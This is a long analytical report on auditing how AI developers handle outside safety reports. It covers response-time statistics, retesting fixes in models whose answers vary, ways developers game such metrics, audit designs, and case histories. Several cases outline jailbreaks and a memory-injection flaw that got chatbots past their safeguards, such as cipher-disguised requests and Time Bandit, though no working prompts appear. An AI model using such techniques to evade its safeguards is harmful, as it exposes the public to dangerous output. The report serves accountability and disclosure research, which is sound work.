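In an invented example, reporters send a developer 21 reports, and an observer follows each for 90 days. The developer gives 12 of them a substantive reply, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 9, 15, 30 and 60 days. The other nine are still unanswered at day 90.

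The median wait for the 12 answered reports is 4 days, because the sixth and seventh shortest waits are both 4 days. For all 21 reports, the median is the eleventh shortest wait, which is 30 days. The nine unanswered reports have each waited more than 90 days, so they rank last, and the median will stay at 30 days no matter when the developer answers them.

| Invented example | Answered reports only | All 21 reports |
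|---|---|---|
| Median time to substantive reply | 4 days | 30 days |
| Average time to substantive reply | 11 days | Unknown, but more than 45 days |
| Answered within 7 days | 67% | 38% |
| Answered within 30 days | 92% | 52% |
| Answered within 90 days | 100% | 57% |

If the developer had answered fewer than 11 of the 21 reports, the median for all 21 would also be unknown and could be reported only as "more than 90 days".

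Response-time figures sometimes leave out open reports. For its Success Index, HackerOne calculated response-time percentiles from resolved reports only. These percentiles describe how resolved reports fared, but a new reporter can't use them to know what to expect.

The calculation is harder when some reports are recent. Suppose that five of the nine unanswered reports arrived only 20 days before observation ended. Counting them as failures is unfair to the developer, which still has time to answer, while dropping them makes it look too good. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, keeps each report in the calculation for as long as anyone observed it:

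S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), over all days i up to t on which a reply arrived

S(t) is the estimated share of reports still waiting for a reply after t days, dᵢ is the number of replies on day i, and nᵢ is the number of reports still waiting and under observation just before those replies. By day 15 the developer has answered ten of the 21 reports, so 52% are still waiting. Observation of the five recent reports ends at day 20, leaving six. The reply on day 30 reduces the share to 52% × 5/6, or 44%, and the reply on day 60 reduces it to 44% × 4/5, or 35%.

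The method therefore estimates that the developer answers 65% of reports within 90 days. Counting the five recent reports as failures would give 57%, and dropping them would give 75%. The estimate assumes that recent reports will be answered at the same rate as older ones, which would be wrong if, for example, the developer had just dismissed its triage team.

### Claimed, verified and silent fixes

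The same 21 reports can illustrate closure. The developer marks seven as fixed. The observer retests those seven and finds that four are fixed and three still have the problem. The observer also retests the reports that the developer never answered and finds that two of those problems are gone.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed closure | 7 ÷ 21 | 33% |
| Verified closure | 4 ÷ 21 | 19% |
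| All fixes found | (4 + 2) ÷ 21 | 29% |

The developer's records list seven fixes, but retesting those seven would confirm only four. Users benefit from six, because two other problems were fixed silently. As with DeepSeek's database, these two fixes count toward safety but not toward responsiveness. The developer may never have read those two reports, and an unrelated update may have removed the problems.

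Some of the 21 reports may have been mistaken, leaving the developer nothing to fix. If an independent reviewer found six invalid, and none of the four verified fixes were among them, verified closure would be 4 ÷ 15, or 27%. Both rates are worth publishing, because the rate for all reports doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of validity, while the rate for valid reports is fairer as long as the developer isn't the only judge.

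These percentages are also imprecise because they are based on few reports. If the 21 reports are a random sample of all those the developer receives, the 95% confidence interval for its verified closure rate runs from about 5% to 42%, so a rival with a measured rate of 30% might be no better.

### Retesting a model whose answers vary

On HackerOne, a company can pay researchers to check a fix, and if the problem still exists, HackerOne returns the report to the triaged state. One careful attempt may be enough to check the fix for an ordinary software bug, but an AI model's answers vary, so a retest has to estimate how often the problem still occurs.

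Suppose the chatbot still gives the wrong dose with probability *p* each time someone asks. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all ten attempts give correct answers, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 26%, because a higher error rate would produce ten correct answers in a row less than 5% of the time. With 60 attempts, all correct, the bound is about 5%. For larger numbers of attempts (n), it is approximately 3 ÷ n.

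| Attempts with no error | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of this result if nobody repaired a 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost zero |

The number of attempts needed depends on how often the error appeared before the repair and how much harm it does. If the chatbot used to get the dose wrong half the time, ten correct answers in a row are strong evidence of a change, because without one this would happen only about once in a thousand tests. If it was wrong one time in twenty, ten correct answers are almost no evidence. The original report should therefore say how many attempts the reporter made and how many failed. A bound of 5% may also be too loose for a serious harm, because if 10,000 parents ask about doses each month, it allows up to 500 wrong answers.

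Testers have to choose the number of attempts beforehand. If an error occurs in 5% of attempts and hasn't been repaired, a tester who runs batches of ten and stops at the first batch without errors has an 84% chance of wrongly confirming a repair within two batches. Testers should also start a new conversation for each attempt and use the same version and settings as the reporter, as far as they can tell.

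Some repairs make an error less frequent without eliminating it. If the chatbot made 12 errors in 60 attempts before the change and one in 60 afterwards, the improvement is almost certainly real, but the problem remains. The safety report should then be labeled "partly mitigated" and would not count toward verified closure. ISO's definition of remediation includes changes that only mitigate a vulnerability, so a company that follows the standard could describe the same result as remediated.

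Reproducibility rules influence which flaws anyone retests. The forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI requires safety vulnerabilities to be reproducible at least 50% of the time, and argues that this is far too strict because a rare failure can still do great damage. SecurityWeek writes that the top reward, $7,500, is for severe problems that are "consistently reproducible". These rules keep the company from investigating flukes and make fixes easy to verify. But the 50% threshold would exclude a chatbot flaw that leads it to recommend a double dose of medicine to one parent in twenty, a rate of only 5%.

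### Variants, other products and later models

If a filter catches only the nurse's exact wording, then 60 or even 600 correct answers show only that this one sentence no longer gets a wrong answer. The model may still fail when a parent gives the child's weight in stones, writes in Spanish or mentions the weight three messages before asking about the dose.

The retest therefore needs a varied set of questions that the people who designed the fix have not seen. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to question variants. If testers pick ten variants at random from a long list and find no errors, as many as 26% of the list could still cause one. Testing 60 variants once each shows more about how broadly the fix works than testing one variant 60 times, although each variant that matters also needs repeated tests.

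Platforms disagree about whether a retest should include attempts to get around the fix. Intigriti asks the researcher to repeat the original demonstration, and treats any variation or workaround as a new report. Bugcrowd's *Submission Retesting* describes researchers repeating the original steps and also trying to get around the patch. A fix that passes on Intigriti has therefore passed an easier test. Intigriti's approach works for conventional software, where a workaround is often a distinct bug with its own fix. It works less well for language models, because rewording a question takes no skill and users do it by accident.

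Other products need testing because people can use the same model in many ways. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which has several families, versions and modes and is available through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products. If the developer put its filter only in its own app, the pharmacy's chatbot would be as dangerous as before. A retest on the pharmacy's website could also fail because the pharmacy was still using an older model, so testers should record where they tested as well as what they asked. Other developers' models that share the flaw need retests too.

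An old problem can return in a later model, because the developer may train it differently or remove a filter that seems unnecessary. Measuring the reopening rate therefore requires a fixed period, such as a year, and a retest whenever the developer replaces the model. HackerOne's *Maturity Framework* recommends that companies have rules for rewarding people who report that a fixed problem has returned or that a fix is incomplete. These rewards give outsiders a reason to keep checking. But if each returned problem or incomplete fix is filed as a new report, the old report stays closed as fixed and the reopening rate stays at zero.

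### How developers can game the measures

Every one of these measures can improve without the developer handling reports any better, even if no one is dishonest. For example, a team with a response-time target will naturally answer the easy reports first. The remedy is to publish each measure with another that gets worse, or fails to improve, when a team takes this kind of shortcut.

| Measure | Shortcut | Paired measure that exposes it |
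|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | Send automatic replies | Time to substantive reply |
| Time to substantive reply | Reject reports quickly | Share of rejections that an independent reviewer would overturn |
| Time to triage | Ask for more information to pause the clock | Total calendar days since the reporter sent the report |
| Time to mitigation | Fix easy problems and leave hard ones open | Share of all valid reports mitigated within 90 days |
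| Share answered within *d* days | Narrow the scope or restrict who may report | Number of reports turned away, with reasons |
| Escalation rate | Rate serious reports as minor | Severity agreement |
| Closure rate | Close reports as duplicates or accepted risks | Verified closure rate |
| Verified closure rate | Block the reported wording, or the whole topic | Retests with variants and with harmless questions |
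| Reopening rate | Log returning problems as new reports | Repeat retests of old fixes |
| Severity agreement | Count only reports where the two sides settled on a rating | First ratings from both sides, before any discussion |

Rejecting reports quickly is the most effective way for a developer to improve its response figures without closing more reports. Suppose the developer in the invented example sent each of the nine neglected reporters a short, specific-sounding rejection on the first day. The share answered would rise from 57% to 100%, and the median response time for all 21 reports would fall from 30 days to one, but verified closure would stay at 19%.

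Published statistics may not show what share of reports a developer accepts. When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, Bugcrowd's page showed that the program validated reports within two hours on average, which Fortune (2023) described as a quick turnaround. The average covered reports "either being confirmed or rejected", so it could have been just as low if nearly all of them had been rejected. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was rejecting reports to improve the figure. By 2026, according to the technology news site DIGIT, Bugcrowd listed 417 rewarded reports for the same program and an average payout of $590.95 over the previous three months. Without the total number of reports, readers can't calculate what share were rewarded.

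An independent reviewer could detect bad rejections by looking for similar reports with different outcomes. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why companies reject bounty reports, pairs reports that describe similar weaknesses but received opposite decisions, then examines whether the reporters' reputations could explain the difference. The same comparison could show whether AI developers treat a nurse's report the same way as a well-known researcher's.

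Duplicate reports need a separate check because the original problem may still be unfixed. The *Maturity Framework* suggests that companies stop treating new reports of a problem as duplicates once it has gone unfixed for 90 days if it is critical, or 180 days if it is high-severity. A simpler check is to count how many duplicate reports refer to a problem that the developer has since fixed and someone has retested.

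Narrowing the scope shrinks the denominator. If the invented developer excluded the nine unanswered reports as out of scope, its median would fall to 4 days. Claimed closure would rise from 33% to 58%, assuming all seven claimed fixes were among the reports it answered.

Restricting who may report has a similar effect, sometimes for good reasons. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) says that low-quality reports had become too numerous for the open-source project's security team to handle. The project now accepts HackerOne reports only from people with a high enough score for their past reports, and asks newcomers to contact it through a chat group instead. The team's HackerOne response times may well improve, partly because it has more time for good reports and partly because HackerOne no longer times its replies to newcomers.

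A developer could also pass any retest based on the nurse's report by making the chatbot refuse every question about medicine, since it would then never double a dose. Testers should therefore mix in ordinary questions that the chatbot ought to answer, such as how to store the medicine, and count refusals as well as errors.

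## How can an outsider audit a reporting channel?

Developers hold most of the data needed for these measures, so an outsider has to obtain it indirectly. There are five practical study designs.

| Study design | What it can estimate | Main bias | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding published policies | What developers promise, and how the promises change | Practice may differ from the promise | Anyone |
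| Using bounty platforms' statistics | Response times and payouts at companies that use the platform | The platform chooses the definitions, and private programs stay hidden | Anyone, for public figures |
| Sending matched test reports | Answer rates, waiting times and repairs for comparable reports | The flaws have to be minor, and developers may recognize the test | Universities, consumer groups |
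| Logging real reports | How long real problems wait, including serious ones | The people who keep logs are unusually skilled or well known | Reporters, coordinators |
| Sampling a developer's records | Every step, including triage and escalation | Some reports never enter the records | Regulators, contracted auditors |

### Policies and platform statistics

Coding policies requires the fewest resources and is the easiest design to repeat. Piao and colleagues also compared archived versions of the policies they studied and found 205 changes to AI-related wording, so the method can reveal when a company quietly withdraws a promise. But it can't show whether a company keeps its promises or whether the claims in its policy are accurate, such as xAI's statement that it usually takes three weeks to resolve a report.

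Platform statistics describe what companies did, using the platform's own definitions. Someone who sends many reports through a platform can publish more informative numbers. XBOW, a company whose AI agent hunts for vulnerabilities, had sent 1,060 reports through HackerOne by June 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's record in finding and fixing software flaws, companies had closed 886 of them, judged 72% of those (about 640) genuine, and fixed 130. Some reports were probably too recent for a fix and others may have described the same flaw, but the acceptance rate still reveals little about how many flaws companies fixed.

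### Test reports in other fields

Researchers have audited data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information, by sending them requests and tracking the responses. California law requires a broker to tell residents what data it holds on them if they ask, normally within 45 days. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one researcher used their own name to send requests to 454 brokers. Of these, 195 never answered, including 69 that had acknowledged the request. Half of the brokers that did answer took six days or less, so leaving out those that didn't would make the industry look prompt. Only 51.5% of all the brokers answered on time.

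Brokers that took requests through a web form answered 71.5% of the time, compared with 42.4% for those that used email. The form may not be the cause of the higher rate, since a company that builds one probably also pays someone to read the requests.

In a second audit, *Let My Data Go*, van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026) sent data brokers 322 deletion requests in the name of one fictitious Californian and 358 requests to stop selling data in the name of another. Only 97 brokers (30%) reported the outcome of the deletion request. About eight brokers gave a wrong answer, such as saying that they had deleted the data of a man who didn't exist. An auditor who already knows the right answer can catch such replies, which a count of responses would record as successes.

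The drop from 57% in the first audit to 30% in the second doesn't show that brokers got worse, because the researchers had changed both the kind of request and the kind of sender. Some brokers may also have ignored a name they thought was fake, and others may have considered the confirmation page an answer. In earlier audits that the researchers list, mostly of websites and apps, response rates ranged from 55% to 93%.

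Experiments with security notices can test whether the sender matters by assigning senders at random. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) describes one in which notices about 240 hacked websites went to their owners and hosting companies. The notices came from an individual with a Gmail address, a university or an established anti-malware organization, with about 80 sites for each. Another 246 hacked sites got no notice. The notices increased cleanup, but the researchers found no evidence that the sender's reputation mattered.

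Maass, Stöver and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 4,754 German websites whose visitor-tracking settings broke privacy rules (*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, 2020). They varied the sender, the wording and whether the notice came by email or letter. They sent a reminder after a month if the problem remained, and explained the study to the owners a month after that. Among owners who got a notice, 56.6% fixed the problem. The rate was 33.9% for emails from computer scientists about privacy and as high as 76.3% for letters from legal researchers about compliance. Those two groups differed in sender, wording and medium, so the gap between them doesn't measure the sender's influence alone.

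In the control group, 9.2% of owners fixed the problem without receiving a notice. If there had been no control group, researchers would have credited those repairs to the notices.

### A test-report audit of AI developers

No one appears to have published such an audit of AI developers' safety channels. The nearest case is *Whisper Leak* (2025), which tested 28 models from 11 providers for a flaw that lets an eavesdropper guess the topic of an encrypted chat. The researchers began reporting it to the providers in June 2025. Four companies fixed it, others declined to, and several never responded. The researchers wanted to get the flaw fixed rather than compare the companies, and they published no response times.

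An audit would need to start with real flaws, because an invented one wastes the developer's time and makes a correct rejection look like a failure. The flaws should also be minor, such as a chatbot giving the wrong storage temperature for a common vitamin, so nobody gets hurt while the auditors wait for a response. If the auditors find something dangerous, like the nurse's dosing error, they should report it immediately and leave it out of the study.

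The auditors would then report each flaw to several developers in the same words, after confirming that it occurs in all of their products. Otherwise one developer might look slow only because its reports were harder. The auditors also have to choose comparable channels, since a security bounty program that redirects a report of a vitamin error to the right form has handled it correctly.

For each report, a computer would choose at random whether it comes from an established researcher or a newcomer. Only the name, the address and a line of introduction would differ. This would show whether someone like the nurse gets the same treatment as a person the safety team has heard of.

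Auditors should set the follow-up dates in advance, perhaps with reminders on days 14 and 45 and a last check on day 90. Otherwise, they may keep contacting the developers they expect to answer and give up on the rest. They also need to reply quickly to developers' questions. When calculating response times, the researchers in the 2025 audit of data brokers subtracted the time they took to supply extra information.

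Somebody outside the coding team would remove company names, product names and signatures from the replies. Two coders who haven't been told the developer or the sender would then decide separately whether each reply is substantive. This blinding won't be perfect, because developers have recognizable stock phrases, but it would keep coders from deciding doubtful cases by their opinion of the company.

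To measure whether reports lead to repairs, the auditors should wait until the end of the audit to report a random sample of the flaws. Developers replace their models often, so a flaw may disappear with the old model even if nobody reported it. If 30% of the reported flaws and 25% of the unreported ones are gone by day 90, the reports probably achieved little.

The design's main weakness is that it uses minor flaws, which a sensible triage team handles last. A developer that answers 40% of reports about vitamins may answer nearly all reports about overdoses. Comparisons between developers are more reliable than each developer's response rate, as long as the developers have similar priorities.

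### How many test reports are enough

The number of reports depends on how small a difference the auditors want to detect. For two groups with true answer rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for the number in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits false alarms to one in twenty when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 80% and 50%, p̄ is 65% and the formula gives (1.322 + 0.538)² ÷ 0.09, or 38.4, so the auditors need 39 reports in each group.

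| True answer rates | Reports needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 39 |
| 80% and 60% | 82 |
| 80% and 70% | 294 |

With two developers, this means 39 different flaws, because a developer could fairly close 38 of 39 reports of the same flaw as duplicates. The formula also treats the reports as independent. They aren't if one employee answers ten of them in an afternoon, so spreading them over several months would help.

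Comparing seven developers at 39 reports each takes 273 reports. But seven developers make 21 pairs, and with a 5% false-alarm rate, about one pair would appear to differ by chance even if all seven were equally responsive. Dividing the 5% by 21 corrects for this, but raises the requirement to about 75 reports per developer, or 525 in total.

A good first study would test whether developers respond differently depending on who sends a report. This takes far fewer reports than comparing developers, because auditors can pool the results from all of them. If they send 12 flaws to each of seven developers, half from established researchers and half from newcomers, each kind of sender has 42 reports. That is enough to distinguish an 80% response rate from a 50% one across all developers. With 12 reports per developer, auditors could reliably distinguish two companies only if one answered about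 half its reports and the other nearly all.

The finding that reputation doesn't matter also calls for caution. According to the formula, 80 websites per group were enough for Çetin and colleagues to reliably detect a rise in the cleanup rate from 50% to about 72%, but they could easily have missed a rise to 60%.

### Project Zero's public log

Serious flaws are unsuitable for testing a reporting channel, but people who would report them in any case can keep a log of their reports. The best precedent is Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software.

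The team gives a company 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets that deadline, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90. It allows another 14 days only if the company commits to releasing a fix in that time. When a company refuses to fix something, the team publishes the details with its own assessment of the refusal, which makes a hasty refusal embarrassing for the company.

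Google Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) says companies had fixed 95.5% of its reports under deadline since the team began. Since February 2015, when the team introduced a 14-day extension, the figure is 96.9%, including fixes made during the extension. Companies fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 reports from this period (85%) within the original 90 days. The team says that before it had deadlines, many fixes took over six months and some never came. It also saw one company respond 40% faster over seven years, but it had no comparison group to show that the deadline was the reason.

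Willis (2025) announced in July that the team would start publishing a notice within about a week of each report. The notice names the company, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. It was meant to alert businesses that build on the affected software, so that they could pass on fixes sooner. It also lets outsiders count the reports still waiting for a fix, which they previously couldn't see until the company fixed the problem or missed the deadline.

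On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 107 reports from 2026. Companies had closed 57 of them, 44 were open and within the deadline, and 6 were overdue. A Kaplan-Meier estimate of the time to closure can include the open reports.

| Reports sent in 2026 | Closed reports only | All 107 reports, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix | 42 days | 71 days |
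| Fixed within 90 days | 95% | 80% |

Leaving out open reports can distort comparisons between years. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists 37 fixed reports, with a median of 75 days and a longest wait of 201 days. Only one report was still overdue when the team last updated the list in March 2026. The 2026 median is 71 days with open reports included, so companies' speed has hardly changed. Counting only fixed reports gives a 2026 median of 42 days, which would make companies seem almost twice as fast as in 2025.

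Five of the six overdue reports concern Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two of these had waited 231 days. The team lists its employer's failures, which is a good sign for the log's honesty, but the log's figures are still too favorable as a guide for other reporters. The team acknowledges that some companies put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so the nurse should expect a longer wait.

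### Logs kept by other reporters and coordinators

A team doesn't have to be famous to keep a log of its reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) describes 53 reports of software bugs that researchers found with AI and checked by hand. Each report followed the same template, which included the version tested and the steps to reproduce the bug, and whoever submitted it tracked the outcome. Maintainers had accepted 37 reports and rejected two, and the other 14 had no clear verdict. The acceptance rate was 95% among decided reports and 70% among all reports.

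Coordinators can build longer records. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to companies, allows 120 days for a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, *SoK* found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians cover only fixed cases, so they have the same defect as the 42-day figure above.

A single reporter's log may reflect the reporter more than the companies. *SoK* gives a fix rate of 93% for reports Project Zero sent from 2019 to 2021, and 5% by November 2026 for 3,216 reports Anthropic sent directly to outside software maintainers. It warns that such programs differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. A coordinator that collected reports from many people on one template could at least compare similar ones. The coordinator should ask people to register each report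 on the day they send it, because those who join later are likely to have a grievance.

For AI flaws, the log would also need the dates of the first substantive reply and of a retest, which Project Zero's log lacks.

### Inspecting a developer's own records

A regulator or contracted auditor could see what happened between the acknowledgement and the reply. They would draw a random sample of reports from every channel, read the files and judge whether staff had rated and closed each report correctly. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Serious reports are rare, so the auditor should sample them more heavily and adjust the totals afterwards.

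Even an auditor with complete access to the records would miss any report that never entered them, such as an email that a support agent deleted. To detect such losses, the auditor could have people the developer doesn't know send 20 test reports in the months before the inspection, then look for them in the files. If five are missing, the developer's statistics probably omit many real reports as well.

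California will require data brokers to undergo regular third-party audits from 2028, according to van Kempen and colleagues. For AI developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public reporting on outside audits of any kind is inconsistent, and that developers' own documents often mention outside evaluators but give little detail on their methods. A developer that hires its auditor can also influence what the auditor examines. The developer and auditor should therefore agree in the contract on the definitions, the sampling method and the right to publish before anyone sees the results.

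### Ethics, legal risk and confidentiality

Test reports take up time that triage staff could spend on real ones. If each takes half an hour, 525 reports would take the seven developers about 260 hours in total, or nearly a working week each. The smaller study of 84 reports would take each developer only six hours. Either study would add to the many AI-generated reports that developers already receive. Reports of genuine flaws are useful to the developer, which is another reason not to invent flaws.

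Deception is harder to justify. In the 2026 audit, van Kempen and colleagues used invented people because a web search for their own names would have revealed the study. They had considered recruiting volunteers, but discussions with their university's ethics board suggested that approval would be almost impossible to get. The board classified the study they did run as not involving human subjects.

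An AI audit could avoid false identities by having real researchers and real newcomers each report flaws they had confirmed themselves. Their reports would be true, and they would conceal only that someone was timing the reply. The study would need several people in each group, because results from just one might reflect that person's reputation. Afterwards, the auditors should tell the developers about the study, as Maass and colleagues told website owners.

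Testers also take a legal risk. Searching for flaws may breach a product's terms of use, and most disclosure policies that don't mention AI offer no protection from legal action. Auditors should get legal advice before they begin and ask only questions that any customer might ask.

Confidentiality terms limit the logs more than the tests. Publishing a notice a week after the report, as Project Zero does, could break the confidentiality rules of Anthropic's and xAI's security programs. Auditors would have to leave out OpenAI's bio bug bounty.

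Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks is more open. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, participants sign no non-disclosure agreement, can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Those terms would suit a matched comparison, but a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks is too dangerous to use as a test. Researchers who find one anyway could report it to several developers and log how each responds.

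## What happened to the reports that researchers have described?

Most of the evidence on how AI developers treat outside reports comes from people who sent one and later wrote about it. The best-documented accounts date from 2024 to September 2026. Nearly all come from researchers and security firms, so they provide little evidence of how developers would treat a report from an ordinary user like the nurse.

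### Automated replies and silence

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, using the safety email address that its bounty program gives for problems with model behavior. In an article for AI Frontiers with Adam Gleave, Barton-Cooper says he attached screenshots of several dangerous answers, including redacted evidence that the chatbot had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. The article appeared in August 2026, at least nine months after his report. Barton-Cooper doesn't mention a retest, so xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling him.

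Mindgard, a security vendor that tests AI systems, fared no better with Anthropic. On April 17, 2026, it emailed Anthropic's user-safety address about jailbreaks that had made Claude give instructions for violent attacks. According to Mindgard's *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning*, the reply began "It looks like you are writing in about a ban on your account" and linked to an appeals form. Mindgard wrote back the same day, corrected the mistake, and asked Anthropic to escalate the report. It says it followed up five times over two weeks, though its own timeline lists only two messages. By May 6 it had heard nothing more, and it published its findings.

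Mindgard waited nineteen days, which is short for security research, where 45 or 90 days is common. It also had a commercial interest in a dramatic story. But the misdirected reply is a failure regardless of how long Mindgard waited, and Anthropic received a correction within hours. AI Directory, summarizing a report in The Verge, says Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

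Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University also had trouble with the same address that month. He had found a way to disguise harmful requests so that developers' filters don't recognize them. Rivasseau writes in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) that he wrote to Anthropic in April and again on May 20 and got "no meaningful feedback". He then contacted several Anthropic researchers using the email addresses on their published papers. One answered, took a detailed report and promised to pass it to the relevant teams.

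Two unconnected reporters had the same problem in the same month, which suggests that the mailbox was failing and that the quality of the reports had little to do with it. The two cases together are much better evidence of this than either alone. Both predate the round-the-clock monitoring team that Anthropic announced on June 30, so the mailbox may work better now.

Rivasseau also reported the technique to OpenAI and Google, so his account is the closest thing to a matched comparison. He submitted a report through OpenAI's content form on May 20 and had a real exchange with support staff within days. They took a full transcript, thanked him and said they had passed the findings to the responsible teams. The form offers no route to publication, but it worked better for him than either of the other channels. He used the reporting function inside Gemini, Google's chatbot, twice on the same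 day and heard nothing.

This is still a poor test of the three companies, because he reported it through an email address at one, a form at another and a button at the third. The technique also worked better on some of their models than on others. It succeeded in all five attempts on Gemini 3 Flash but in only one of five on GPT-5.5, unless he combined it with another known jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button in Gemini and found that it gives no acknowledgement and no way to track a report. Google's silence may therefore be due to the button's design rather than to how carefully Google reads reports. By June 5, Rivasseau had noticed that Gemini 3 Flash was giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers, which could reflect an unannounced partial fix or an unrelated update.

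Rivasseau saw a possible effect at Anthropic too. His technique depended on switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and he had advised the company to make reasoning compulsory. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, was the first Anthropic model whose reasoning could not be switched off. Rivasseau would "like to believe" that he influenced the decision, but he also describes a trend toward compulsory reasoning, and Anthropic may have settled the design before it heard from him.

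Silence of this kind isn't new. Boucher and colleagues, who reported flaws in commercial language systems some years earlier, also got little response.

### Answers without a known fix

Mindgard's other report went to Snap, whose Snapchat app includes a chatbot called My AI. Mindgard sent the report on April 29, 2026, and Snap replied in less than a day. Snap's security team had decided that the behavior "may not be ideal" but was not a direct security vulnerability for Snapchat's users or infrastructure. The team noted that users see a warning about harmful answers before they start, and closed the report as informative.

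Mindgard disagrees with the decision because a warning does little to stop a chatbot from helping someone plan an attack, but accepts that the process worked. Snap answered promptly but never claimed to have fixed anything.

Adam Gleave describes a milder version of this problem. He runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, and he knows people at several other developers. In the AI Frontiers article, he and Barton-Cooper write that the labs listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for improving safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a given finding. Gleave and Barton-Cooper have also needed personal contacts to get findings to the right teams.

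That is a general impression from someone with unusually wide experience, without dates or individual cases. Developers also work with FAR.AI as a tester, so a stranger would probably get less attention.

OpenAI responded differently to two requests for a security contact that the security company Tenable sent within two weeks. When Tenable emailed on December 10, 2024, OpenAI replied the same day and invited it to send the report in the same thread, which Tenable did at once (Tenable, 2025). On December 23, Tenable asked for a contact again, about a flaw that could let attackers tamper with what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and got an automatic message pointing to Bugcrowd. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* records that OpenAI asked a week later for the technical details of the "support ticket", and that Tenable had to explain that it was reporting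 a security problem.

Tenable reported to OpenAI both times, so neither Tenable's reputation nor OpenAI's general policy can explain the difference. It might be due to timing, since the second request arrived two days before Christmas. Tenable wrote in both advisories that OpenAI had not yet deployed a fix.

### Reports that needed a second attempt

Some reports succeeded only after the reporter tried again, found another route or went public.

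Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when it produced what looked like another person's medical records. He reported this through OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd. According to his account in *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. A follow-up was marked as a duplicate. He then filed another report with "URGENT" and "CRITICAL DATA BREACH" in the title.

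OpenAI reopened the case after a wider internal review confirmed an underlying technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It rated the report P1, the highest priority, fixed the problem and paid $2,000. According to Uzonyi, the evidence was the same as at the first rejection, and only the rigor of the review had changed.

He writes in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data were real, but in the chronology he writes that it did not. The second version is more believable because it fits OpenAI's narrower acknowledgement that he saw output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information". The chronology has no dates, so readers can't tell how long he waited.

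Uzonyi argues that when a report contains specific, consistent personal details, the company should check its records before dismissing them as made up by the model. An earlier case supports checking, but also shows why such details alone prove little. On May 29, 2025, an anonymous researcher emailed OpenAI's disclosure address about what seemed to be other users' conversations, including a detailed financial analysis of an obscure Kazakh company. The researcher received an automatic acknowledgement, then no answer to a follow-up in June. On July 15 the researcher posted a public warning, and OpenAI's security team wrote the next morning, 48 days after the original report.

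Nothing had leaked. A bug had turned audio recordings that were too long into empty questions, and the model had made up answers, including Kazakh company figures. OpenAI had already fixed the bug. The researcher accepted this explanation and apologized for the false alarm. A reply from a person in the first week could have prevented the public warning.

Other reporters have turned to a coordinator. David Kuszmar discovered a ChatGPT jailbreak called Time Bandit in November 2024. He tried and failed to reach OpenAI directly, according to SC Media, which cites the news site BleepingComputer. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, which draws on the same report, OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd. Kuszmar went to CERT/CC, which notified OpenAI on December 16 and reproduced the jailbreak several times. CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search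 functions* (2025) 45 days later, on January 30. By then OpenAI had mitigated the problem, and a spokesperson thanked Kuszmar for the disclosure. CERT/CC doesn't describe a retest, so this counts as a claimed fix.

CERT/CC then handled two jailbreaks, one of them also from Kuszmar, that worked on most of the leading chatbots. It notified five developers on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published on April 25. Only DeepSeek has a statement on file. DeepSeek, which had not answered Wiz two months earlier, replied within three weeks that this was a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and that it would keep improving its protections.

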